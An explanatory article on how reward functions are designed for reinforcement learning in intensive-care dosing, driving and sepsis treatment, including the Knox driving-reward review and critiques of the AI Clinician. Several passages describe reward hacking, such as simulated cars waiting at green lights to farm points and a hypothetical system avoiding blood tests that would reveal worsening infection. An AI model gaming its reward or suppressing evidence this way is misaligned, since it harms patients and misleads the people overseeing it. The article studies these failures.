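# How rewards are specified for AI systems that advise or act in high-stakes settings

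## What a reward is and how it can miss what people want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score, called the reward. Designers write a rule that scores what happens, rather than specifying the right decision for every situation, and a training procedure adjusts the system to raise its total score. The method became widely known through game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, and researchers also apply it to driving, chatbots, hospital treatment and health messages sent to phones. In a game, the rules define winning and losing, so a win can score +1 and a loss −1. No such rules define success in treating a patient, so the designers have to invent the score.

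### States, actions and returns

For example, a system might advise doctors in an intensive care unit on a drug for low blood pressure. Every four hours, it receives the patient's latest data and recommends no dose, a low dose or a high dose. The *state* is the description of the patient at that moment, including blood pressure, kidney function, age and the doses so far. The *action* is the dose. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and doses over one patient's stay. A three-day stay contains 18 decisions.

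The *reward function* assigns a number to each step or outcome. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a simple one for intensive care: +100 at the end of the trajectory if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies. All earlier steps score zero. The *return* is the total over one trajectory, usually with a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

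G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the +100 that follows the eighteenth decision counts for about 84 points at the first one. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 17, so any points available earlier in the stay count for more relative to survival. The discount is therefore part of the goal. Because the same dose can help one patient and fail another, training searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average over all the trajectories that the policy could produce.

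### Objective, reward and metric

The true objective, the reward and the metric are easy to confuse. The *true objective* is what the people concerned want, which is for the patient to live, keep working kidneys and go home to a tolerable life. They may never have written it down, and they cannot measure all of it. The *reward* is the ±100 at the end of the stay. The *metric* is the number people use to judge the finished system. In intensive care, this is commonly an estimate, from old records, of how patients would have fared under the new policy (off-policy evaluation), or the share of recommended doses that match what doctors gave. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a good score on a historical dataset is no evidence that a policy will improve care.

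*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains how three ways of scoring behavior are related. A utility function G(τ) scores a whole trajectory τ. A performance metric J(π) scores a policy π by the average of G over the trajectories it produces. A reward function scores single steps, and its sum over a trajectory, leaving discounting aside, is G. Choosing a reward function therefore ranks every possible policy, including many that the designer has never imagined. A flawless training procedure will find the top-ranked policy, whether or not anyone would want it.

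Knox and colleagues recommend that the utility implied by the true reward should, if possible, be equivalent to the main metric used to judge the result. This prevents a mismatch between the reward and the metric, but both can still leave out something people care about. Suppose both count survival but not kidney damage. A policy that saves slightly more patients by giving doses that ruin their kidneys will score well in both training and evaluation. A separate count of patients on dialysis three months later would reveal the harm. Scoring well on the reward while doing badly by the true objective is called *reward hacking*.

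### Delayed, proxy and partially observed rewards

A *delayed reward* arrives long after the actions that earned it. In the dosing example, survival is known only after 18 doses, and the +100 doesn't show which doses helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Riachi and colleagues note that a single all-or-nothing reward at the end makes this problem worse, so the system needs more data to learn from.

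A *proxy reward* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. One example is a point for every normal blood pressure reading, but patients can die with normal blood pressure. Zhao gives two more examples from healthcare. A reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early, and a reward for following a treatment can ignore whether the treatment helps.

A *partially observed reward* comes from a person or sensor that sees only part of what happened. If the dosing system loses points for bad blood results, an infection that nobody tests for doesn't lower its score. Riachi and colleagues point out that if such a system also chose the tests, it might stop suggesting regular blood tests, since evidence of a worsening infection would lower its score. Information can also be missing for reasons the system doesn't influence. For example, a hospital record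 may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not whether a nurse gave it.

One reward can have all three difficulties. For example, a system might receive a score at discharge equal to the fall in a measure of organ failure between admission and the last blood test. This score comes late, replaces health with a measure of organ function, and depends on which tests the staff happened to order. Reducing one difficulty can also make another worse. Computing the measure every four hours would shorten the delay, but the system would then be rewarded throughout the stay for improving the proxy rather than the patient's health.

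### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate steps so that the system learns faster. The system is then trained on the sum of the original reward and the shaping reward. Shaping is tempting when the outcome comes late, and Knox and colleagues found it widespread in published rewards for driving.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a classic failure in training a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on a 1999 paper of the same title, reduce the problem to a row of positions where every move loses 1 point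 and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 points for each move forward, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. If future points are not discounted, repeating these two moves forever earns more than reaching the goal.

The same thing can happen with a drug dose. Suppose every patient arrives with low blood pressure and stays for 18 decisions, with no discount applied to later rewards. A steady policy raises the pressure once and holds it there. 90% of patients survive, so the expected end reward is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. A stop-and-start policy withdraws the drug whenever the pressure is normal, lets it fall, and raises it again, for a total of nine rises. Only 80% survive, so the expected end reward is 60. The designers then add 10 points for every rise in blood pressure from low to normal.

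| Policy | Survival | End reward alone | With +10 for each rise | With a potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90% | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Stop and start | 80% | 60 | 150 | 60 |

The bonus has made the worse policy the best one, at the cost of ten more deaths per hundred patients. The last column shows a repair. The designers give every state a number Φ, its *potential*, and pay the system the change in potential at each step:

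F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. Suppose low pressure has a potential of 0, normal pressure 10, and the end of the stay 0. A rise now adds 10 to the reward and a fall subtracts 10. The end of the stay also subtracts 10 if the patient's last reading was normal. The shaping rewards add up to zero under both policies.

This holds for any potential, because the sum telescopes. Over a trajectory of T steps, with each shaping reward discounted in the usual way, the total is

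(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the end state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on the patient's condition on arrival, which no later dose can change. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking does not change. The end state's potential matters because if a stay that ended on a normal reading kept a potential of 10, the system would gain 10 points for that reading, whether or not the patient lived.

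*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this form and traced well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lack it. The paper also shows that unless the designers know more about the problem, any change that lacks this form may make a poor policy the best one, except for multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them.

The guarantee is only that the best policy under the original reward stays best, so if the original reward ignores kidney damage, the shaped one will too. It does not ensure faster learning, which depends on a well-chosen potential. Klassen explains that the ideal potential would be the best return still obtainable from each state, but knowing those returns would leave little to learn. Riachi and colleagues suggest basing a potential on an estimate of the patient's risk of death, and observe that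 published sepsis systems have used intermediate rewards that do not follow the formula. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, notes that a potential attaches numbers throughout the task and is hard for a person to inspect. A short list of bonuses for subgoals is easy to inspect but can mislead the system.

Knox and colleagues separate reward terms that measure a desired outcome from shaping terms, which hint at how to reach it. A penalty for the cost of a drug measures something the hospital cares about, and trading a little of it against survival can be right if the terms are weighted correctly. A penalty for departing from the usual dose is a hint about method, and it will count against the system for choosing a better dose when the usual one is wrong. They advise designers to define the two kinds of terms separately and to report the return with and without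 shaping. Otherwise, a shaping term can speed up learning but lower the best achievable result without anyone noticing.

### Advising and acting

So far the example has assumed that the patient receives the recommended dose. That would be true of a pump that sets its own rate, but an adviser's recommendation goes to a doctor, who may accept, change, delay or ignore it. Zhao therefore describes the policy in force as a joint one of human and machine. The survival that earns the +100 results from both the the system's recommendations and the doctor's decisions.

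Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model the simplest version. The doctor has a usual practice, π_base, the system recommends π_alg, and the doctor follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level. The policy that patients experience is the mixture

π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

They prove that even rare departures from the advice can make the mixture arbitrarily worse than either policy alone. Consider a two-step version of the dosing example. In usual practice, the doctor gives a low dose and stops it at the next decision, and 85% of patients survive. The system recommends a high dose followed by a slow taper, which raises survival to 95%. If the doctor stops a high dose abruptly, only 40% survive, while tapering a low dose leaves survival at 85%. If the doctor follows each recommendation half the time, a quarter of patients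 get the full plan, a quarter get the abrupt stop and half start on the low dose. Survival is then 0.25 × 95 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.5 × 85, or about 76%, nine points below usual practice. The system's advice improves survival only if θ, the probability that the doctor follows each recommendation, exceeds about 0.82.

Low adherence occurs in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. But overriding can also help, because people notice things the system does not. In the same experiment, overrides raised profits on products in their growth stage. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because it did not account for which items fold. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose choosing recommendations that maximise the return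 from the mixture of the recommended policy and the person's own, instead of assuming perfect obedience. Their formula does not fit every case, since a doctor who halves the recommended dose may be following neither policy.

The records must therefore list the recommended dose and the administered dose separately. Otherwise, training will reward or penalize the system for outcomes that the doctor's correction produced. Rewarding the system whenever the doctor accepts its advice avoids the wait for an outcome, but acceptance is again a proxy, and the easiest way for the system to gain it is to recommend what the doctor was going to do anyway.

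### Whose objective

The *principals* are the people or organizations whose aims the system should serve. For the dosing system, they include the patient, the family, the doctors and nurses, the hospital, and whoever pays for the stay. Knox and colleagues list more for a car, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents. They add that the proper weight of each may differ between regions and even between uses of the same vehicle.

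Principals can disagree even when none of them is mistaken about the facts. Suppose that a cautious plan saves 90% of patients with an average stay of ten days, and a brisk plan saves 88% with an average stay of six. If the reward is +100 when a patient survives and −100 when a patient dies, minus c points per day of stay, the cautious plan scores an average of 80 − 10c and the brisk plan 76 − 6c. The brisk plan scores higher when c is greater than 1. A family may set c at 0, and a hospital with a queue for beds may set it at 2. Patient data can't show which of them is right, so the designers settle a dispute between principals when they choose c. Zhao asks designers to document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, and to treat it as a fault in the specification if small changes in the reward produce very different policies.

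Zhao also advises against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because training can produce a policy that breaks them in exchange for reward elsewhere. If the penalty for a forbidden dose is 1,000 points, a policy that gives the dose to one patient in a thousand loses an average of one point per patient. At c = 1, it can make up that point by shortening the average stay by a day.

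## Driving rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

A self-driving car that learns from reward earns points for covering distance and loses points for collisions. The designers choose the point values, which determine how many kilometres of driving offset a crash. Knox and colleagues checked these values in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They published their review in 2021 and a revised version in a journal in 2023. The review covers every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They chose ten papers for closer study and asked their authors for missing details.

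### The eight checks

The review proposes eight checks, most of which need no training run.

| Check | What the designer looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving rather than its results, with no guarantee that the best policy stays best | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, none of the 8 examined closely with a guarantee |
| Preference order | Two trips that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
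| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that the reward accepts and people would not | None of 9 rewards demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits that earn the trained car extra points | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people and have no effect on the score | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
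| Trial and error | Changes to the reward that make one training method produce better driving | All 8 author teams who described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, the discount, the time step or what ends a trip | 9 of 10 papers |

In the 2021 version, failing any of the first four checks is a definite fault in the reward, and failing any of the others is a warning. The 2023 version also counts missing attributes as a definite fault. A warning is less conclusive. For example, a designer who tunes a reward by trial and error may still end up with a sound one.

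The shaping terms rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and penalized them for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the 13 papers with clear shaping, eight were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight described its shaping terms separately from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping. Only three reported their cars' return. In the other five, it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor training or from a policy that did what the reward encouraged.

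To find a loophole, the designer takes a recorded trip that contains a bad habit, removes the habit while changing as little else as possible, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the habit. In the review's mild case, cars in a racing game missed the best path because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger case involving Roach, a popular system that learns to drive in the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward gives the car points at every step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars learned to sit through a short green light and collect more points when it turned red again. In many training runs the cars eventually unlearned this, but the fully trained cars still slowed down as they approached green lights.

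Searching for such habits takes a lot of work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating driving rewards, but called it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in complex traffic. The checks on preference order and risk tolerance take much less work, because they compare only two or three simple trips.

### A crash or a parked car

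For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presumed that any reasonable group of principals would prefer the parked car. They could estimate how nine of the ten rewards would score each car. In the tenth paper's task, collisions appeared to be impossible.

Under the reward published with CARLA in 2017, a car that crashes can score higher than one that stays parked. The car earns 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It loses up to 2 points each for entering the opposite lane and driving on the pavement, and up to 0.00002 for collision damage. Suppose a car on a 1 km route reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the opposite lane after 500 metres and wrecks itself. It scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points, while a parked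 car scores 0 and a car that arrives safely scores 1,003. The damage penalty equals the reward for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Another of the rewards deducts 10 points for a crash, which a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns back in about a fifth of a second.

These scores depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths. They also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards in training. Knox and colleagues invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the overall result to hold. Discounting would not fix the CARLA reward, because it would shrink the penalties, which come with the crash, more than the points for progress, which come before it.

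### How many kilometres per crash

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but a reward can do that and still accept far too many crashes. The check on risk tolerance adds a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and finds the probability *p* of arriving at which driving and parking have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores +10 and a crash halfway scores −5. Then

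0 = 10p − 5(1 − p)

so 15p = 5, and p = 1/3. The reward is indifferent between parking and a car that crashes on two trips out of three. To turn this into a distance, Knox and colleagues count the successful trips for each crash, which is p/(1 − p), and add the half trip that ends in the crash:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10

This reward therefore favours driving whenever the car crashes less often than once per 10 km.

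The same formula, run backwards, gives the crash score needed for a stricter standard. To demand one crash per 500,000 km, the designer sets

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 = 500,000

so p/(1 − p) = 49,999.5, and p is about 0.99998. With parking at 0, the crash must score

G(crash) = −p/(1 − p) × G(success) = −49,999.5 × 10 = −499,995

or about −500,000. The result is easy to check if the car earns 1 point per kilometre. The original −5 is then 5 points of progress minus a collision penalty of 10, and −499,995 is 5 points of progress minus a penalty of 500,000. At 1 point per kilometre, the penalty in points equals the number of kilometres that the car must cover for each crash.

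One of the two rewards that passed the preference check was for crossing an intersection. It gave +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated scores of 0.8 for crossing safely in four seconds, −10.1 for crashing halfway and −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit. Trying to cross therefore scores the same on average as waiting when p, the chance of crossing safely, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. With a path of about 20 metres, that is one crash every 110 metres. For the other reward, which was for driving among pedestrians, the equivalent rate is about one crash every kilometre. Under the seven rewards that failed, driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

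Human drivers do far better. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives 315 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers in their fifties, or one per 511,000 km. The rate is one per 668,000 km for drivers in their sixties and one per 112,000 km for drivers aged 16 and 17. Knox and colleagues multiplied the crash risk for drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37 to account for drunkenness, which gives one crash per 3,000 km. None of the nine rewards required even that level of safety, although one of them was for a racing game, where road-safety standards do not apply.

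Society would probably accept a car that crashes more often than a driver in their fifties. Knox and colleagues suggest very rough bounds for the crash rate at which society would rather keep the car off the road. The law lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, so the limit should lie somewhere between one crash per 112,000 km and one per 3,000 km. The collision penalty in the 10 km example would then be between 3,000 and 112,000 points, at least 300 times the original penalty of 10.

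Knox and colleagues propose another way to set the penalty, which is to score every outcome in a currency so that designers don't have to invent weights for unlike things. They cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, a figure for pricing small reductions in the risk of death, which was $11.6 million in 2020. About one in 250 crashes involving drivers in their fifties is fatal. If each fatal crash killed one person, the average cost of these crashes would be about $46,000 from deaths alone. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, a reward in dollars would favour driving as long as the car crashed less than once per 46,000 km. Counting injuries and repairs would make the standard stricter, but designers would still have to justify valuing a kilometre at $1.

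### Heavy penalties and cars that will not move

A crash penalty of 500,000 points causes problems early in training, when a car that crashes every kilometre scores about −500,000 per trip and a parked car scores 0. Training may settle on parking, and the car then gets no more practice. On this view, a reward has to be lenient about crashes or the car will never learn to drive, so a sensible choice of reward fails the check on risk tolerance.

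Experiments have produced cars that hardly move. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two earlier systems whose reward functions penalised collisions but did not reward progress. After training, one tended to stand still and the other settled at close to zero speed. This is weak evidence against heavy penalties, because parking is the best policy under such a reward however small the penalty is. A third reward is more relevant because it favoured smooth driving, but its large safety penalties dominated and the car drove too cautiously.

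Cars can also stop for reasons unrelated to crash penalties. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach on larger batches of experience, it failed to set off on many routes because a stationary car still earned a high reward for its position and heading. Its driving score, which combines distance completed with deductions for infractions, fell from 34 to 2.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use carefully designed shaping. They also point out that the penalty a learner can handle depends on how well it drives, so a lenient penalty would have to grow as the car improved. The true reward, however, describes the task and should not change. They suggest fixing the true penalty at a level that people would accept on the road, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it gradually.

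In the 10 km example, with a penalty of 10, a car that crashes every 20 km scores better than a parked one. Once the car averages 200 km between crashes, the designers can raise the penalty to 100, and so on up to the full value of 500,000, when the reward again ranks policies as they intended.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They leave it to future research to show that cars can learn under rewards that pass their first three checks. The final stages look the hardest, because a car that crashes once in hundreds of thousands of kilometres gives the training procedure very few crashes to learn from, and each one changes the average score greatly.

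### Tuning by trial and error

All eight author teams that described their design process reported a version of the same routine. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of several terms, trained a car, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

Rewards designed this way can fit the conditions of the trials too closely. A collision weight that produces good driving on one set of roads, with one training method and a short training run, may not do so under other conditions. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final car for longer than the trial versions, which would change the conditions. Tuning also distorts comparisons between training methods, because the reward suits the method the designers used while adjusting it. Knox and colleagues called the practice "ill-advised" in the first version of their review, but by 2023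 they wrote only that it had "unexamined consequences".

They accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune a separately defined shaping reward, because shaping is part of the learning method and doesn't change the task. Designers may also change the true reward when they learn more about which outcomes matter by watching a car. If a car brakes safely but so late that it frightens passengers, the designers have learned that the reward should include passengers' experience.

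Trial and error may explain why the review found no catastrophic loopholes. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. But trial and error could easily miss a preference for crashing over parking, because the designer watches cars that are already moving and never sees one choose whether to set off.

Language models now do some of this tuning. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote candidate rewards for a racing game from text instructions. A model that can interpret images then compared the results, and people added feedback. Some of the resulting cars were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing system. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a language-model agent writes the terms of a driving reward, and the rewards are judged by how often the car completes its task. This speeds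 up the search, but someone still has to choose the score that guides it. A completion rate counts crashing and never setting off as equal failures, so designers can't use it to check which one a reward favors.

### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still write many driving rewards by hand. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes the usual terms as keeping up speed, following the lane and avoiding collisions. In a typical example, from *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car gains points at each step for distance along the lane and for speed, and loses points for straying from the lane's centre. A final bonus or penalty depends on whether it completes the route, crashes or leaves the road. The lane-centre term is shaping by the standards of the Knox review. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025)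 lists another common term, a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car could collect indefinitely.

The weight on collisions can vary widely even within one project. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two driving systems with identical networks but different rewards. The collision weight is 0.5 in the simpler reward and 3 in the more detailed one.

Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the Knox review, removed most of the shaping. Their reward for each step is

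r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

Here, RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each p is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the trip and subtracts T = 1. The car can earn at most 100 points on a route, so it gains nothing by waiting at green lights. A car trained with this reward scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, compared with 22 for Roach, and hit other vehicles about a seventh as often. Much of that gain came from training on 300 million samples instead of 10 million. With equal data and the best batch size for each reward, the scores were 38 for this reward and 34 for Roach's.

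The new reward still scores a crash on the road higher than staying parked. A crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 points, and staying parked scores 0. A crash after 99% of the route scores 98, only 2 points less than arriving safely. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty T small so that the reward would not penalise a beginner for setting off. For driving a 2 km route to score higher than parking only if the car crashes less than once per 500,000 km, T would have to be 25 million.

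A car can still learn to drive carefully from this reward, because it misses most of the points if it crashes early. The reward works for comparing ways of driving in a simulator, where the designers want every car to set off. But it would be a poor guide to whether a car should set off in a snowstorm, when a sensible driver might stay at home.

Knox and colleagues pointed out another weakness of rewarding each unit of progress equally. A taxi that always stops halfway receives the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second.

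Some recent systems first learn to imitate human drivers and then train on a reward. Imitation gives them the competent starting policy that Knox and colleagues recommended. For example, in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model that processes images and language, reinforcement learning cut the rate of leaving the road from 24% to 12% in simulated driving.

However, the reward in this second stage often scores the car's planned path against a recorded human one, which is a proxy for safe driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that training on such a reward produced the best match to recorded drives but the lowest success rate, 78.1%, when the car had to drive for itself. The planner's speed error rose from 0.64 metres per second after imitation to 0.70 after training on the reward. To find out why, the researchers raised the speed in the first segment of recorded human paths by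 1 metre per second and scored the paths again. The average score changed by less than 0.001, so training on the reward did little to correct the planner's speed.

Other rewards also score a model's written explanation of its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model rewarded for the quality of its reasoning, the agreement between its reasoning and actions, and the quality of its path. When the researchers rewarded only the reasoning, it improved, but the path and the agreement got worse. The reward for its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, also covers collisions and jerky movement. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5's score on questions about driving fell by 33.7 percentage points after reinforcement learning. It suggests that the reward for agreement is the probable cause, based on a comparison of three models whose rewards differ in several ways.

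These published rewards do not show how companies train the cars that carry passengers on public roads. Jaeger and colleagues note that the software that plans a car's path has traditionally followed hand-written rules, and they leave transferring their own system from simulator to real car for future work.

California requires companies testing automated cars on public roads to report every collision and the number of miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues observe that each measure covers only distance and one kind of bad event, and doesn't account for how difficult the driving was. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. A cautious safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions, so the car looks safer by miles per collision but worse by miles per disengagement.

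## Sepsis treatment advice trained on 90-day survival

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood, and too much fluid can build up and damage them. The best doses remain uncertain, and practice varies widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a system called the AI Clinician to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors.

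The treatment system's reward depends only on whether the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. This avoids the shaping terms and hand-tuned weights of the driving rewards, and survival is close to what most patients want. But the reward comes long after the doses. The system also had to learn from records of what doctors did, because it could not experiment on patients.

### From hospital records to a dosing policy

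Komorowski and colleagues started with 17,083 admissions for sepsis in MIMIC-III, a research database from a teaching hospital in Boston. They kept up to 72 hours of each stay around the estimated onset of sepsis and divided that period into four-hour blocks. Each block has 48 variables, including age, vital signs, blood results and urine output.

Almost no two blocks have the same 48 values, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group became a state, and two further states marked survival and death. The researchers divided the fluid given in a block into five levels (none and four ranges) and did the same for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions.

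Next, the researchers counted how often patients who received a given dose in a given state moved to each of the other states four hours later. They used these frequencies, written T(s′ | s, a), to predict what a dose will do. For each state, they excluded any dose that doctors had given fewer than five times, so the system could recommend only treatments with some record of use.

The reward is +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 at every other step, with a discount γ of 0.99. The value of dose a in state s is an average over the states that may come next:

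Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here, V(s′) is the value of the best dose in the next state. Training starts from a random policy, calculates these values and switches each state to its highest-valued dose. It repeats the last two steps until no dose changes.

The researchers did this 500 times with different groupings of the patients, each time training on 80% of the admissions. They kept the policy that looked best on the remaining 20%, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because the database did not record 90-day survival. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time under the policy, compared with 17% in practice.

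### One reward for fourteen decisions

The average trajectory in the Boston data has 14.4 steps, so about 14 decisions share a single reward of +100 or −100. Discounting leaves them with nearly equal credit, since a +100 that follows the fourteenth decision still counts for 88 points at the first. Patients may also receive up to three months of other care, such as surgery or cancer treatment, between the last dose and the outcome.

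The system can assign credit only by comparing many patients who passed through the same states. Suppose a high dose leads to a stable state 70% of the time and to a worse one 30% of the time, and these states have values of 80 and 20. The high dose is then worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. If a low dose leads to the stable state only 60% of the time, it is worth about 55. This calculation uses the data well because every patient who reached the stable state contributes to the estimate of 80. But it requires that patients in the same state be alike in every way that affects both the choice of dose and the outcome.

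The data are sparse for this purpose. The 750 states and 25 doses make 18,750 combinations to estimate, and the training sample has about 197,000 decisions. That is an average of roughly 10 per combination, but the decisions are spread very unevenly because of doctors' habits.

### Rare doses with high values

In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for states where it recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors gave. In one such state, patients had mostly normal readings. Doctors most often gave them 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the rebuilt system recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor.

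The common treatment had 161 records, with 148 survivors and 13 deaths, so its average end reward was about 84. The recommended aggressive treatment had six records, and all six patients survived, for an average of 100. But six survivors are weak evidence that the recommended treatment is better. If its true survival rate were 92%, the same as the common treatment's, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. Even at 80%, they would all survive about a quarter of the time.

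Choosing the dose with the highest estimated value makes this worse. The estimate for a dose with hundreds of records is close to its true average, while the estimate for a dose with six may be far too high or too low. Among many doses, some rare ones will be overestimated by chance, and training selects them. Ji and colleagues found this to be common. In the 100 states where the recommended dose was rarest, it had an average of 6.4 records, compared with 154.5 for the usual treatment. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87.

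They also had a clinician compare the model's predictions with two patients' full medical notes. The first patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors had reduced or stopped both treatments. The policy would have restarted them at higher doses, which risked causing fluid in her lungs. The model also predicted that she would probably leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, which doctors would not normally allow.

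This second error came partly from how the researchers attached the late reward to the records. The published code cuts off each trajectory after 20 blocks and adds the 90-day outcome there, so a patient who is still on high doses at the cut-off appears to go straight from those doses to survival. Among trajectories that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% in the training data had the patient on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 52.8% in the model's simulations.

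The second patient had advanced lung cancer, which the state description did not include. All five simulations predicted survival. In reality, the patient, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon after moving to comfort care. His death receives a reward of −100, the same as a preventable death. More data would not fix that, because the reward does not account for the change in his aims.

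### Estimating a policy's value from old records

The AI Clinician did not treat the patients in these databases, so its designers relied on off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors chose the treatments it recommends.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and each need one decision. Doctors give 80 of them a low dose and 20 a high dose. The new policy would give the high dose 90% of the time. Each patient's weight is the probability of their dose under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy.

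| Dose received | Patients | Survivors | Average return | Weight per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 60 | 50 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| High | 20 | 18 | 80 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 |

The doctors' policy has an average return of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56. Under the new policy, the low-dose patients have a total weight of 80 × 0.125 = 10 and the high-dose patients 20 × 4.5 = 90. The new policy's estimated average return is (10 × 50 + 90 × 80) / 100 = 77.

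The estimate is right if the two groups of patients were alike. But if doctors gave the high dose to patients who were already doing better, part of the 21-point gain comes from the patients' health rather than the dose.

Longer stays add another problem, because the weights for each decision multiply. A single dose that the policy would never give would reduce a stay's weight to zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore treated their policy as giving the recommended dose 99% of the time and each of the other 24 doses with equal probability the rest of the time. If doctors were equally likely to give any of the doses, a stay with no disagreements would still have about 2,400 times the weight of a stay with one. In a dataset of 1,000 stays with one disagreement each and one stay with none, the stay with none would have 70% of the total weight, and the estimate would depend largely on whether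 that patient survived.

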